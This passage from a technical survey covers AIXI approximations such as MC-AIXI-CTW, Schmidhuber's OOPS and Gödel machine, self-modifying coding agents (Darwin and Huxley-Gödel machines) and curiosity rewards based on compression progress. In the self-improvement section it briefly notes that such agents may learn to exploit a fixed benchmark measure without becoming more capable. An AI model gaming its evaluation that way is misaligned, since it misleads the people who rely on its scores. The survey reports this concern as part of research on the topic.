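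In principle, MC-AIXI-CTW values information as AIXI does, but it counts only reward received within its search horizon. Planning over the agent's whole remaining life would have taken too much computation, so Veness and colleagues used the longest practical fixed horizon and made the agent act at random some of the time.

### Budgets the designers set by hand

At step $t$ of the learning phase, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly exploration fades and is not a discount on reward. The designers chose $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$, the context depth and the search horizon separately for each game, but allowed 500 simulations per action in every game.

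| Game | Context depth (bits) | Bits per cycle | Search horizon (steps) | $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 32 | 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 11 | 8 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Tiger | 96 | 11 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 13 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 4 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 25 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 6 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
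| Kuhn poker | 42 | 8 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Partially observable Pacman | 96 | 26 | 4 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

A context depth of 96 bits covers about 24 cycles of history in the grid but fewer than four in Pacman.

A large share of the agent's actions are random. The schedule makes about 393,000 random moves over 500,000 cycles of tic-tac-toe, and about 92,000 over 250,000 cycles of Pacman. Even if the agent played Pacman forever, the expected total would only approach 100,000. In this respect the designers decide when the agent learns, because the schedule depends only on the step number. The agent explores just as much in a game it already understands as in one it doesn't.

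### Results on nine games

The games were small by later standards, but the agent started each one without knowing the rules. In Tiger, a pot of gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door to the gold and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening a door after one report loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after two matching reports gains about 6.7, so a good player listens at least twice. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30 points, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. Listening twice, standing up and opening a door takes four actions, which equals the search horizon for that game.

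Veness and colleagues trained the agent with random exploration, then turned exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources the agent needed to play optimally or nearly optimally in the eight smaller games. The last column shows the reward when a simpler planner replaces ρUCT. That planner runs the same number of simulations but builds no tree and chooses every action after the first at random.

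| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
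| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The two Tiger games, where the agent has to give up reward to get information, needed by far the most simulations. The search tree helps in Extended Tiger because standing up is useful only if the agent then opens the right door, and a simpler planner that continues at random opens the wrong one just as often. In most of the other games, this planner did about as well as the tree search. The designers attribute this to their modest choice of games, where an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

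The learning curves compare the agent with U-Tree and Active-LZ, two earlier agents that also build trees from their history. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in all eight games. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly. U-Tree did well in most games, but its statistical tests were too slow for it to complete the longer runs.

Pacman was the hardest test problem, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent does not know the layout of the 17 by 17 maze. It senses the walls next to it, whether food or a ghost is in its direct line of sight, and whether there is food close enough to smell. It loses a point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost catches it, and it gains 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze. Its average reward rose with experience and with the number of simulations per action, which ranged from 500 to 5,000.

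After training, the agent avoided walls, looked for food and ran from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the designers list no reward for catching one. It also moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. A four-step horizon would explain this, since every direction looks the same if nothing of interest lies within four steps.

### What the agent's settings hide

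The one-door corridor shows how a short horizon discourages experiments. Suppose the door is $d$ unpaid steps away. Over a horizon of $m$ steps, the agent earns an average of $0.75m - d$ points if it checks the room and comes back when the room is empty, and $0.5m$ if it stays. The trip is better only if $m$ is greater than $4d$. With the longest horizon in the table, 12 steps, the agent would check a door two steps away but would have no reason to check one three steps away. This is true even if it has a million actions left, because at every step it looks only 12 steps ahead.

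Random actions can take the agent through the door, and it will remember what it found. The agent becomes less likely to get through this way as the door gets further away and as the random actions get rarer.

With too few simulations, the planner can miss the benefit of looking even if the horizon is long enough. In the first simulations that enter a rewarding room, the agent continues at random and often leaves. The estimated value of looking stays too low until the search tree grows past the observation and the planner starts to respond to it. Veness and colleagues replaced the random continuations with a learned prediction of the planner's own choices. This clearly improved results in the cheese maze, and they report similar behaviour in the other games they tried.

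Another weakness of the predictor is that it predicts everything the agent sees. In Pacman, 16 of its 24 context trees predict bits of the observation and only eight predict the reward. Suppose a display in the corridor shows 16 random bits after every action, followed by the reward. A suffix tree can use an older bit only after it has split on all the newer ones. To learn how the lever affects the reward, it must therefore split on the 16 random bits, which divide the agent's experience into 65,536 contexts, and learn the lever's effect separately in each one.

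The display also disrupts planning. Almost every one of 500 simulations would produce a new pattern of bits and start a new branch, so the search tree would rarely grow beyond one step. The agent cannot choose a smaller learning target that leaves out the display.

Veness and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, and that the full Bayesian solution to exploration is intractable unless the planning horizon is unrealistically small.

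### Sampling whole programs

Another way to approximate AIXI is to sample from the full range of programs. Veness and colleagues mention a 2008 algorithm by Pankov that samples programs according to their algorithmic probability, and a related method by Schmidhuber that samples from the Speed Prior. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) describes a sampling scheme that uses statistical estimates in place of AIXItl's proofs. The scheme weights programs by length and limits their running time according to how fast the model runs compared with the environment.

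MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures but computes its average over hypotheses exactly. A method that samples programs as hypotheses can in principle discover a rule that no suffix tree can express, but it has to draw the right program first. If it chooses each bit by a coin toss, it draws a given 30-bit program about once in a billion attempts. The expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the program's length, as the running time of Levin search does.

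### Successors that change what the agent models

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, kept the context trees and the planner but replaced the most recent bits with *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions about the history. For example, a predicate can test whether the infection rate has risen since yesterday without going through every bit in between. The original paper had suggested this extension.

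Yang-Zhao and colleagues' main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people. The agent could do nothing, vaccinate or quarantine, and it saw only test results. The designers supplied 1,489 predicates, and an automatic procedure chose among them before the agent started to act. The procedure took 500 random groups of eight predicates, discarded the predicates in each group that did not help to identify when a particular reward was likely, and kept those that survived most often. An earlier criterion for choosing such features also counted how compactly they described the sequence of states. Yang-Zhao and colleagues dropped that term because it has no inherent connection to reward.

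The agent did better than U-Tree and another method based on decision trees, and it learned plausible policies. When vaccines were weak it quarantined people almost all the time, and when they were strong it relied mostly on vaccination. With features from a standard selection method, it learned nothing useful. Even with the procedure's predicates, the agent kept vaccinating the same people after further doses had stopped helping, because the predicates did not contain enough information to detect this. The procedure also kept some arbitrary predicates about past sequences of actions, possibly by chance, since each predicate appeared in fewer than three groups on average.

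Here the designer decides what the agent could learn about, and the selection procedure narrows this down by relevance to reward. The agent makes neither choice, and it still explores at random, at a rate that falls to 3 percent and stays there.

A fixed set of predicates causes errors that more experience can't correct. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, therefore let a human operator add new models while the agent is running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to the reward the agent received, so predicting irrelevant observations badly doesn't lower a model's weight if it predicts reward well. A new model starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture so far, so it isn't penalized for being added late.

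A proven bound limits the total squared difference between the agent's predicted values and those given by the best sequence of available models. The bound grows in proportion to the number of times the best model changes, but only logarithmically with the number of models. It does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

In the experiments, a program took the role of the operator. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the model with the lowest weight, and the share of informative predicates in the new models rose from 5 percent in steps of five percentage points. The agent adapted faster than a version in which each new model inherited the weight of the one it replaced, most clearly in a game where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger. In rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree, though it eventually reached optimal play. The agent decides how much weight to give each model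 but does not look for the facts it is missing, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues admit puts a "huge burden of learning" on the human expert.

Other work tries to reduce the computation that planning requires. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. It then estimates the value of each action, assuming that it will go on to behave as it predicts. Kim and Lee argue that the original proof of its long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. They replace these assumptions with random exploration at a constant rate, but the resulting guarantee is only approximate.

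Kim and Lee also built a working version of AIQI, their agent without a model of its environment. It uses context trees to predict its future reward, rounded to one of 9 or 13 levels. It uses observations only as context for these predictions and runs no simulations. In biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time.

The comparison gave the older agent far fewer simulations per action than it had needed for nearly optimal play in 2011. It had 200 instead of 5,000 in rock-paper-scissors, and 40 instead of 500 in the grid. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

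AIQI's designers decided that it should learn to predict only reward. Its horizons in these games were again 4, 2 and 12 steps. It doesn't simulate futures, so it can't work out in advance what an experiment would teach it and relies on random actions instead. In these games nearly all its actions are random at first, and the random share then falls to a constant rate.

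## OOPS and the Gödel machine

MC-AIXI-CTW runs on a real computer because it ignores most of the programs that AIXI considers. Another way to save computation is to keep every program in the search and use what earlier searches found. Levin search starts every problem afresh, without using earlier results.

In 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a simple remedy called Adaptive Levin search. Whenever it solved a problem, it raised the successful program's probability by a set learning rate and lowered the probabilities of the others. Schmidhuber later objected that an adjustment that suits one problem can slow the search for a solution to the next by an unknown amount. The method also could not improve its own adjustment rule.

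### How OOPS reuses solutions

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* presents OOPS, a 2002 search method that solves a series of tasks in a given order. When OOPS finds a program that solves the current task, it *freezes* the program, storing it where no later program can overwrite it. Later programs can call a frozen program or run an edited copy of it.

Reuse helps because it shortens programs. Suppose the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, so each takes 6 bits. Writing a particular five-instruction routine from scratch takes 30 bits. If the routine is frozen and a program can call it with two instructions, the call takes 12 bits. A program that needs the routine therefore becomes $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) times as probable.

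OOPS runs each program while still writing it, adding an instruction only when the code so far requests one. If the partial program exceeds its share of the time, OOPS undoes the program's changes to memory and tries a different instruction.

Code that is already running can also change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow it. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber (2002) calls this a *bias shift*. The bias is the probability distribution over programs that guides the search, so a program's first instructions can redirect the search for the rest of its code.

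For each new task, OOPS sets a time limit and spends half of it on programs that begin with the most recent successful program. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which may still call frozen ones. If neither half produces a solution, OOPS doubles the limit and tries again.

If the aim is one program that solves the whole series of tasks, a fresh program has to solve every task so far, while an extension of the latest solver only has to solve the new one. The latest solver already handles the earlier tasks without requesting another instruction, so it never reaches the added code on those tasks.

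### What the division costs

Suppose a solver has probability $P$ and needs $k$ steps. A bias-optimal search would find it within $k/P$ steps. OOPS gives the solver's half of the search only half the time, which doubles this figure. The earlier rounds, with their smaller limits, together take about as long as the last round, which doubles it again. Undoing changes to memory takes at most as long as making them, which adds another factor of two. OOPS therefore needs about

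$$2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac{k}{P} = \frac{8k}{P}$$

steps. This is Schmidhuber's count. It leaves out the possibility that the last time limit is larger than necessary, which can nearly double the total once more. It also leaves out hardware overhead, and he expects a total slowdown of less than 100 on ordinary computers.

Only one of these factors of two comes from splitting the time between extensions and fresh programs. The others come from guessing the time limit and cleaning up memory, which Levin search on a real machine also has to do. Earlier solutions therefore make up for the split once they double the probability of the next solver.

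They can do far more than that. Suppose a solver needs 1,000 steps and earlier learning raises its probability from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-4}$.

| Probability of the solver | Bias-optimal search | OOPS |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 1,024,000 steps | 8,192,000 steps |
| $2^{-4}$ | 16,000 steps | 128,000 steps |

The search becomes $2^{10-4} = 64$ times faster. The factor of 8 is the same in both rows, so it cancels.

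OOPS never adapts how it splits its time, so even after it has found the best possible solver for all future tasks, it may spend up to half its time looking for alternatives. Frozen programs also become harder to use as they accumulate. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely programs takes about ten bits, which offsets part of the saving from reuse. Schmidhuber expects many later programs to consist largely of knowledge about how to find and use the earlier ones.

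### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can solve every size, but the search for that program gets no reward for partial progress.

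With an initial set of 71 instructions, OOPS could not solve the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within a week on an ordinary PC. Schmidhuber therefore trained it first on an easier family of tasks that also has a short recursive solution. Given a number $n$, the program had to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. He added two instructions for these tasks, for a total of 73. OOPS then worked through 30 of the easier tasks in order of size, followed by 30 sizes of the Hanoi puzzle.

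| Task | Total steps so far | Approximate time | What OOPS found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and twos, $n = 1$ | 480,000 | under 1 second | a program for this case only |
| $n = 2$ | $10^7$ | 10 seconds | an extension |
| $n = 3$ | $10^8$ | 1 minute | an extension |
| $n = 4$ | $2.85 \times 10^9$ | under 1 hour | an extension |
| $n = 5$ | $3 \times 10^9$ | a few minutes later | an extension |
| $n = 6$ | $3.07 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.3 days | a fresh program that works for every $n$ |
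| $n = 7$ to 30 | $3.07 \times 10^{10}$ | 20 milliseconds later | the same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | $3.07 \times 10^{10}$ | under 1 millisecond later | a single move |
| 2 disks | $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ | over 1 day | a fresh program |
| 3 disks | $5.41 \times 10^{11}$ | 3 days | a fresh program that works for any number of disks |
| 4 to 30 disks | $6.79 \times 10^{11}$ | 4 days | the same program |

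One half of OOPS's search kept extending its first program until the result was long and clumsy, and then the other half found a five-instruction program that replaced it. On the last 27 Hanoi tasks, OOPS spent most of its time carrying out the solution, since the moves for 30 disks alone took 33 billion steps.

The successful Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three look up the solver for the ones and twos and raise the probabilities of the instructions in it. The other seven build the recursive Hanoi procedure without calling that solver. The whole program had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$ with this bias shift, whereas the last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ without it.

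Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at "a factor of 1000 or so", which means a few days of search instead of several years. He calculated this from the probabilities and did not run the slower search to completion. The two figures above differ by a factor of about 2,000, or about 1,000 if the comparison also removes the adjustments he had made by hand.

Those adjustments were part of the help OOPS received. Schmidhuber chose both families of tasks and their order, and before each family he raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He also told the program how many disks there were and gave it a symbol for each peg. Such choices can matter more than anything OOPS learns. If he had used hindsight to keep only the seven instructions in the Hanoi procedure, the procedure's probability would have been $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about 13,000 times higher than it was with the training.

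The order of tasks matters because search time grows exponentially with the number of new bits each task requires. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might find an additional 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps within a minute, but could not find an additional 300-bit one for centuries. A good teacher therefore keeps each step small, since a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than searching for the final solution directly. OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, although later agents were designed to do so.

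*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) reports similar gains and limits in a separate system. The system searches for Scheme programs, raises the probabilities of constructions that appeared in earlier solutions, and can reuse the solutions themselves. It needed 8,413,333 trials to find the logical function "nand" but only 427,582 to find "nor" immediately afterwards. It also found a program for the fourth power that applies its squaring program twice, in slightly fewer trials than squaring had taken. It had not found the factorial function when Özkural stopped that search after more than a day.

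### Learning measured as saved time

A search that can check its answers will eventually solve any solvable task without learning anything. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, conclude that the value of learning on such tasks lies in the time it saves. They extend the theory of universal search from ordinary programs to systems that behave partly at random, including language models that write out their reasoning step by step. For the largest speed-up that training data $D$ can give in finding a solution $h$, they state that

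$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h : D),$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the number of bits of information that the solution and the data share. Six shared bits make the search 64 times faster, as in the table for OOPS, and a speed-up of 1,000 corresponds to about ten bits.

The logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generated the data. If this program is 20 bits long, even unlimited data can speed up the search by a factor of at most about a million. A learner therefore has less to gain in simple worlds, although people usually think of them as the easiest to learn from. Achille and Soatto point out that if the data came from the universal prior itself, there would be nothing to learn.

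They also derive how the saving grows with the amount of data. They assume that the information shared by two stretches of data grows as a power $\beta$ of their length, a pattern that researchers have proposed for human writing. For a solution of $T$ steps and $n$ tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word), they obtain

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = T^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

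With $\beta = 1/2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the formula gives 50 bits for 10,000 tokens, 95 bits for a million, and at most 100 bits for any number of tokens.

Without a penalty for time, a system can reach the best possible result by brute force and learn nothing it could use elsewhere. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and suggest measuring intelligence by success per unit of time or computation. Their theorems cover only tasks whose answers can be reliably checked, and an agent in an unknown world usually has no such check for a plan that covers its whole lifetime.

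### Why OOPS is not enough for an agent

OOPS needs to undo the effects of every program it rejects. It can do so in a simulation, but a physical robot can't always return to where it was. Testing a policy over an agent's whole life also takes that whole life, so the agent could test only one.

A good searcher may fail as an agent even when it can repeat a trial. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial $n$, the left box contains $100n$ Swiss francs and the right box contains $2^n$. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a searcher that looks for the policy with the best results so far will choose it. In the tenth trial, the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box contains 1,024. To choose correctly, the agent has to predict a reward it has not yet seen.

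Schmidhuber outlines an agent with two copies of OOPS, one searching for a better model of the world and the other for a better plan within that model. Each gets a limited amount of computation time before every action. He leaves open whether this is a nearly optimal way to spend the time.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes that an agent should prove what a change to its program would achieve, because it cannot test every change. The Gödel machine starts with a policy for acting in the world, which can be any existing learning algorithm, and runs it alongside a *proof searcher*. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A rewrite may change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

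The designer of a Gödel machine supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Each processing step uses up part of that life, so the utility function automatically accounts for the time spent computing. In the usual setting for AIXI, by contrast, the environment does not change while the agent computes.

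The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. It divides its time among them as in Levin search. The techniques can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences and recorded facts about the machine's own memory, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.

The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a *target theorem* of the form

$$u(\text{rewrite at time } t_1) > u(\text{continue searching at time } t_1),$$

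where $u$ is the expected utility. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. If $t_1$ has already passed when the check ends, the machine does not switch.

If a rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the searcher can use OOPS to look for the next rewrite. It then spends half its time on extensions of the last successful proof technique and half on fresh techniques.

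Schmidhuber illustrates the Gödel machine's advantage over AIXItl with a Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its policy. In his example, the axioms imply that pressing a lever repeatedly brings the highest possible reward. AIXItl would first go through its enormous setup phase and earn nothing during it. A short proof may show that it is better to stop the setup and press the lever, and the Gödel machine can make that change as soon as it finds the proof.

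The machine can also rewrite its policy to run experiments if it can prove that their expected benefits outweigh their drawbacks. This lets it divide its interaction time as well as its computation time. The axioms about the environment serve the same purpose as AIXI's prior, so the designer still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable.

### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* states that if the Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, it will not miss a much better rewrite by accepting the first improvement it finds. This is because the value of "continue searching" in the target theorem includes the value of every rewrite that the searcher would find later.

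Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns half a point per step. It has found a rewrite that would earn 0.6 points per step but delete the proof searcher. Switching now would earn 600 points. If the searcher would take another 100 steps to find a rewrite that earns 0.9 points per step, waiting would earn $50 + 810 = 860$ points. The target theorem is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. If finding the better rewrite would take another 900 steps, waiting would earn only $450 + 90 = 540$ points, and the theorem is true. The two options earn the same if the search takes 750 steps.

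The same reasoning applies to rewrites of the proof searcher. A rewrite affects which further rewrites the machine can find, and the utility in the target theorem includes the effects of those later rewrites. Schmidhuber therefore needs no separate procedure for improving how the machine improves itself.

The theorem does not ensure that a Gödel machine will find a proof, and a machine that never finds one keeps its initial policy permanently. The theorem's guarantee is also relative to the initial proof searcher, because it compares a rewrite only with what that searcher would find later.

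A Gödel machine's axioms can be consistent but false. If they wrongly state that a door leads to a large reward, the machine can prove that it should rewrite itself to go through the door. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving an improvement under a given utility function does not prove that the agent can solve tasks beyond its resources.

### Objections to the Gödel machine

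Schmidhuber named the machine after the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power. A machine with limited resources must also ignore every rewrite whose proof is too long for it to find. For some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

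Schmidhuber replies that humans face the same limits, and that if no proof exists, they "cannot do much either". He also argues that many useful proofs should be easy, because the machine only has to show which of two options is better, without calculating the exact value of either. For example, it may be simple to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the brief interruption.

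His comparison with humans is not quite fair, because engineers often adopt changes they have tested but cannot prove to be improvements. To adopt even an easy improvement, the machine must prove something about what its own search would otherwise have found.

A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to choose the initial division of time between the proof searcher and the policy. If the searcher gets 1 percent, a proof that takes it a million steps arrives after 100 million total steps. A larger share leaves less computation for acting well in the meantime. Changing this ratio is one of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber lists, but the machine has to find the proof for it while still running under the old ratio.

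The searcher also starts with all the inefficiency of Levin search. Suppose it writes proof techniques in a language with 73 equally likely instructions, the number in the Hanoi experiment. A technique of ten instructions has a probability of about one in $4 \times 10^{18}$. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the technique would get one step about every 136 years. The machine could rewrite the searcher to remove this inefficiency, but only after the original searcher had found a proof that justified the rewrite.

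A designer can help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, so the searcher does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems to add for a practical machine. Nobody appears to have built a full version, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) still describes the original as a "theoretical construct". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a self-improvement scheme as equivalent to the Gödel machine, with the same guarantee of optimality. This guarantee also covers only changes with a certified proof.

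### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Schmidhuber had worked on self-improving programs that relied on experience before he proposed the Gödel machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) traces this work to his 1987 diploma thesis, which applied an evolutionary program-writing method to itself. In 1994 he turned to agents that change their own learning rules during a single life without resets. Their *success-story algorithm* periodically undoes changes that were not followed by a lasting rise in reward per unit of time. He dates OOPS to 2002 and the Gödel machine to 2003. He considers self-improving software practical now, but thinks full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself.

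Recent systems named after the Gödel machine also rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (May 2025) introduces a system, DGM, that starts with one coding agent, which is a language model surrounded by code that lets it read and edit software. The agent modifies its own code, and DGM tests the result on a benchmark. The language model stays the same, so any gain comes from the surrounding code.

DGM keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly selects parents from it for new variants. It favors agents with higher benchmark scores, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, so a weak agent can become the ancestor of a strong one. A new variant joins the archive only if its code compiles and it can still edit software, because otherwise it could not produce further variants. DGM cannot change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, whereas a Gödel machine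 could in principle rewrite any such rule.

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. In 2025, Wang and colleagues therefore proposed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which rates an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, HGM keeps a probability distribution over each clade's success rate. It chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling, drawing one success rate from each clade's distribution and developing the agent whose clade has the highest draw.

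Suppose agents A and B each have two descendants, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

| | Own successes | Successes of the descendants | Success rate of the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 | 20 and 20 of 60 | 39% |
| Agent B | 20 of 60 | 30 and 40 of 60 | 50% |

A ranking by individual scores puts A ahead of B, while HGM usually picks B. If HGM starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it picks A about one time in 60. With a tenth as many attempts and the same success rates, it would pick A about one time in four. The rule therefore spends more time on agents that look less promising while there is little evidence about them.

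This brings HGM closer to the target theorem, which also accounts for the later rewrites that a change makes possible. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of every clade would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. HGM can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced, so it can judge a promising agent with no descendants only by the agent's own score.

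Published scores do not show which selection rule is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that DGM's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also cites two scores on a 60-task set: 56.7 percent by Wang and colleagues, apparently for HGM, and 78.3 percent by Liu and colleagues in 2026. These systems used different language models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports 56.7 percent for DGM's best agent in another comparison.

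*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) proposes a different way to choose parents. A judge compares candidates in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

Every such rule depends on the quality of the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* objects that DGM and HGM use a fixed measure of success. Agents may eventually reach the maximum score or learn to exploit the measure without becoming more capable. Its system also searches for better evaluators, but it accepts a new one only after an independent check against known correct results. AIDE², another system from 2026, keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

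## Compression progress and PowerPlay

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, OOPS learned from easier tasks that its designer had picked. An agent without a teacher has to work out what it can learn next. One rule for this, *compression progress*, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* traces the rule back to programs he wrote in the early 1990s. His later method, PowerPlay, makes a problem solver invent its own tasks.

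### A reward for saved bits

A *compressor* is a program that encodes data in fewer bits. Any predictor can serve as one, because the agent only has to store the predictor and the observations it predicts incorrectly. The agent keeps its complete history and runs a learning algorithm that tries to improve the compressor. Each improvement produces a reward for the controller, a separate component that chooses the agent's actions and tries to maximize this reward.

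Let $h_{t+1}$ be the history up to step $t+1$, and let $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ be the compressor before and after learning from the latest observation. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the compressor $p$ and everything in $h$ that it fails to predict. The simplest form of the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

Both compressors have to encode the same history. If the old one encoded only the earlier, shorter history, each new observation would add bits only to the new compressor's total and could hide the improvement.

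Suppose the agent has stored 1,000 bits from each of three displays in its corridor. The first blinks on and off, which the compressor already predicts. The second shows coin tosses. The third follows a rule that the compressor has not yet learned. The table shows each record's compressed size in bits as the learning algorithm makes three passes over it.

| Display | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Total reward |
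|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking light | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Unknown rule | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 850 |

The third display brings a reward of 400 in the first round, 450 in the second and nothing in the third. The total reward from a fixed record cannot exceed its initial length, so the agent eventually loses interest in any display that stops showing something new.

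A reward for past progress can also guide an agent to places it has never been. In Schmidhuber's example, the agent's world contains red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds white noise. After opening a few of each, the controller can learn to open the next unopened red box. It can learn this from the progress that red boxes have led to so far, without any information about what the next one contains.

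Schmidhuber describes a second measure that also counts the compressor's running time. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the number of bits, so halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit, as in Levin search.

Calculating the reward takes a lot of computation, because the time needed to test a compressor on the whole history grows in proportion to the history's length. After a million steps, comparing two compressors takes about two million predictions. The agent can run these comparisons in occasional "sleep" phases, but then the reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it. The working systems of the 1990s used only part of the history. The controller also has to anticipate that the reward from any one regularity will run out, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do this well.

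### The same data can interest one learner and bore another

In standard information theory, an observation is surprising if it was improbable. By that measure, white noise on a screen is always surprising, while a dark room soon stops being surprising. Schmidhuber regards both as boring because neither allows any further compression.

Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, was rewarded for prediction errors, so it could keep seeking out noise forever. In 1991 he changed the reward to improvements in prediction. One version used a second neural network that learned to predict how much the first would change. Noise pushes the first network's predictions in all directions, but these changes largely cancel out, so the second network can learn to expect little net change. In his experiments, this agent explored better than one that acted at random.

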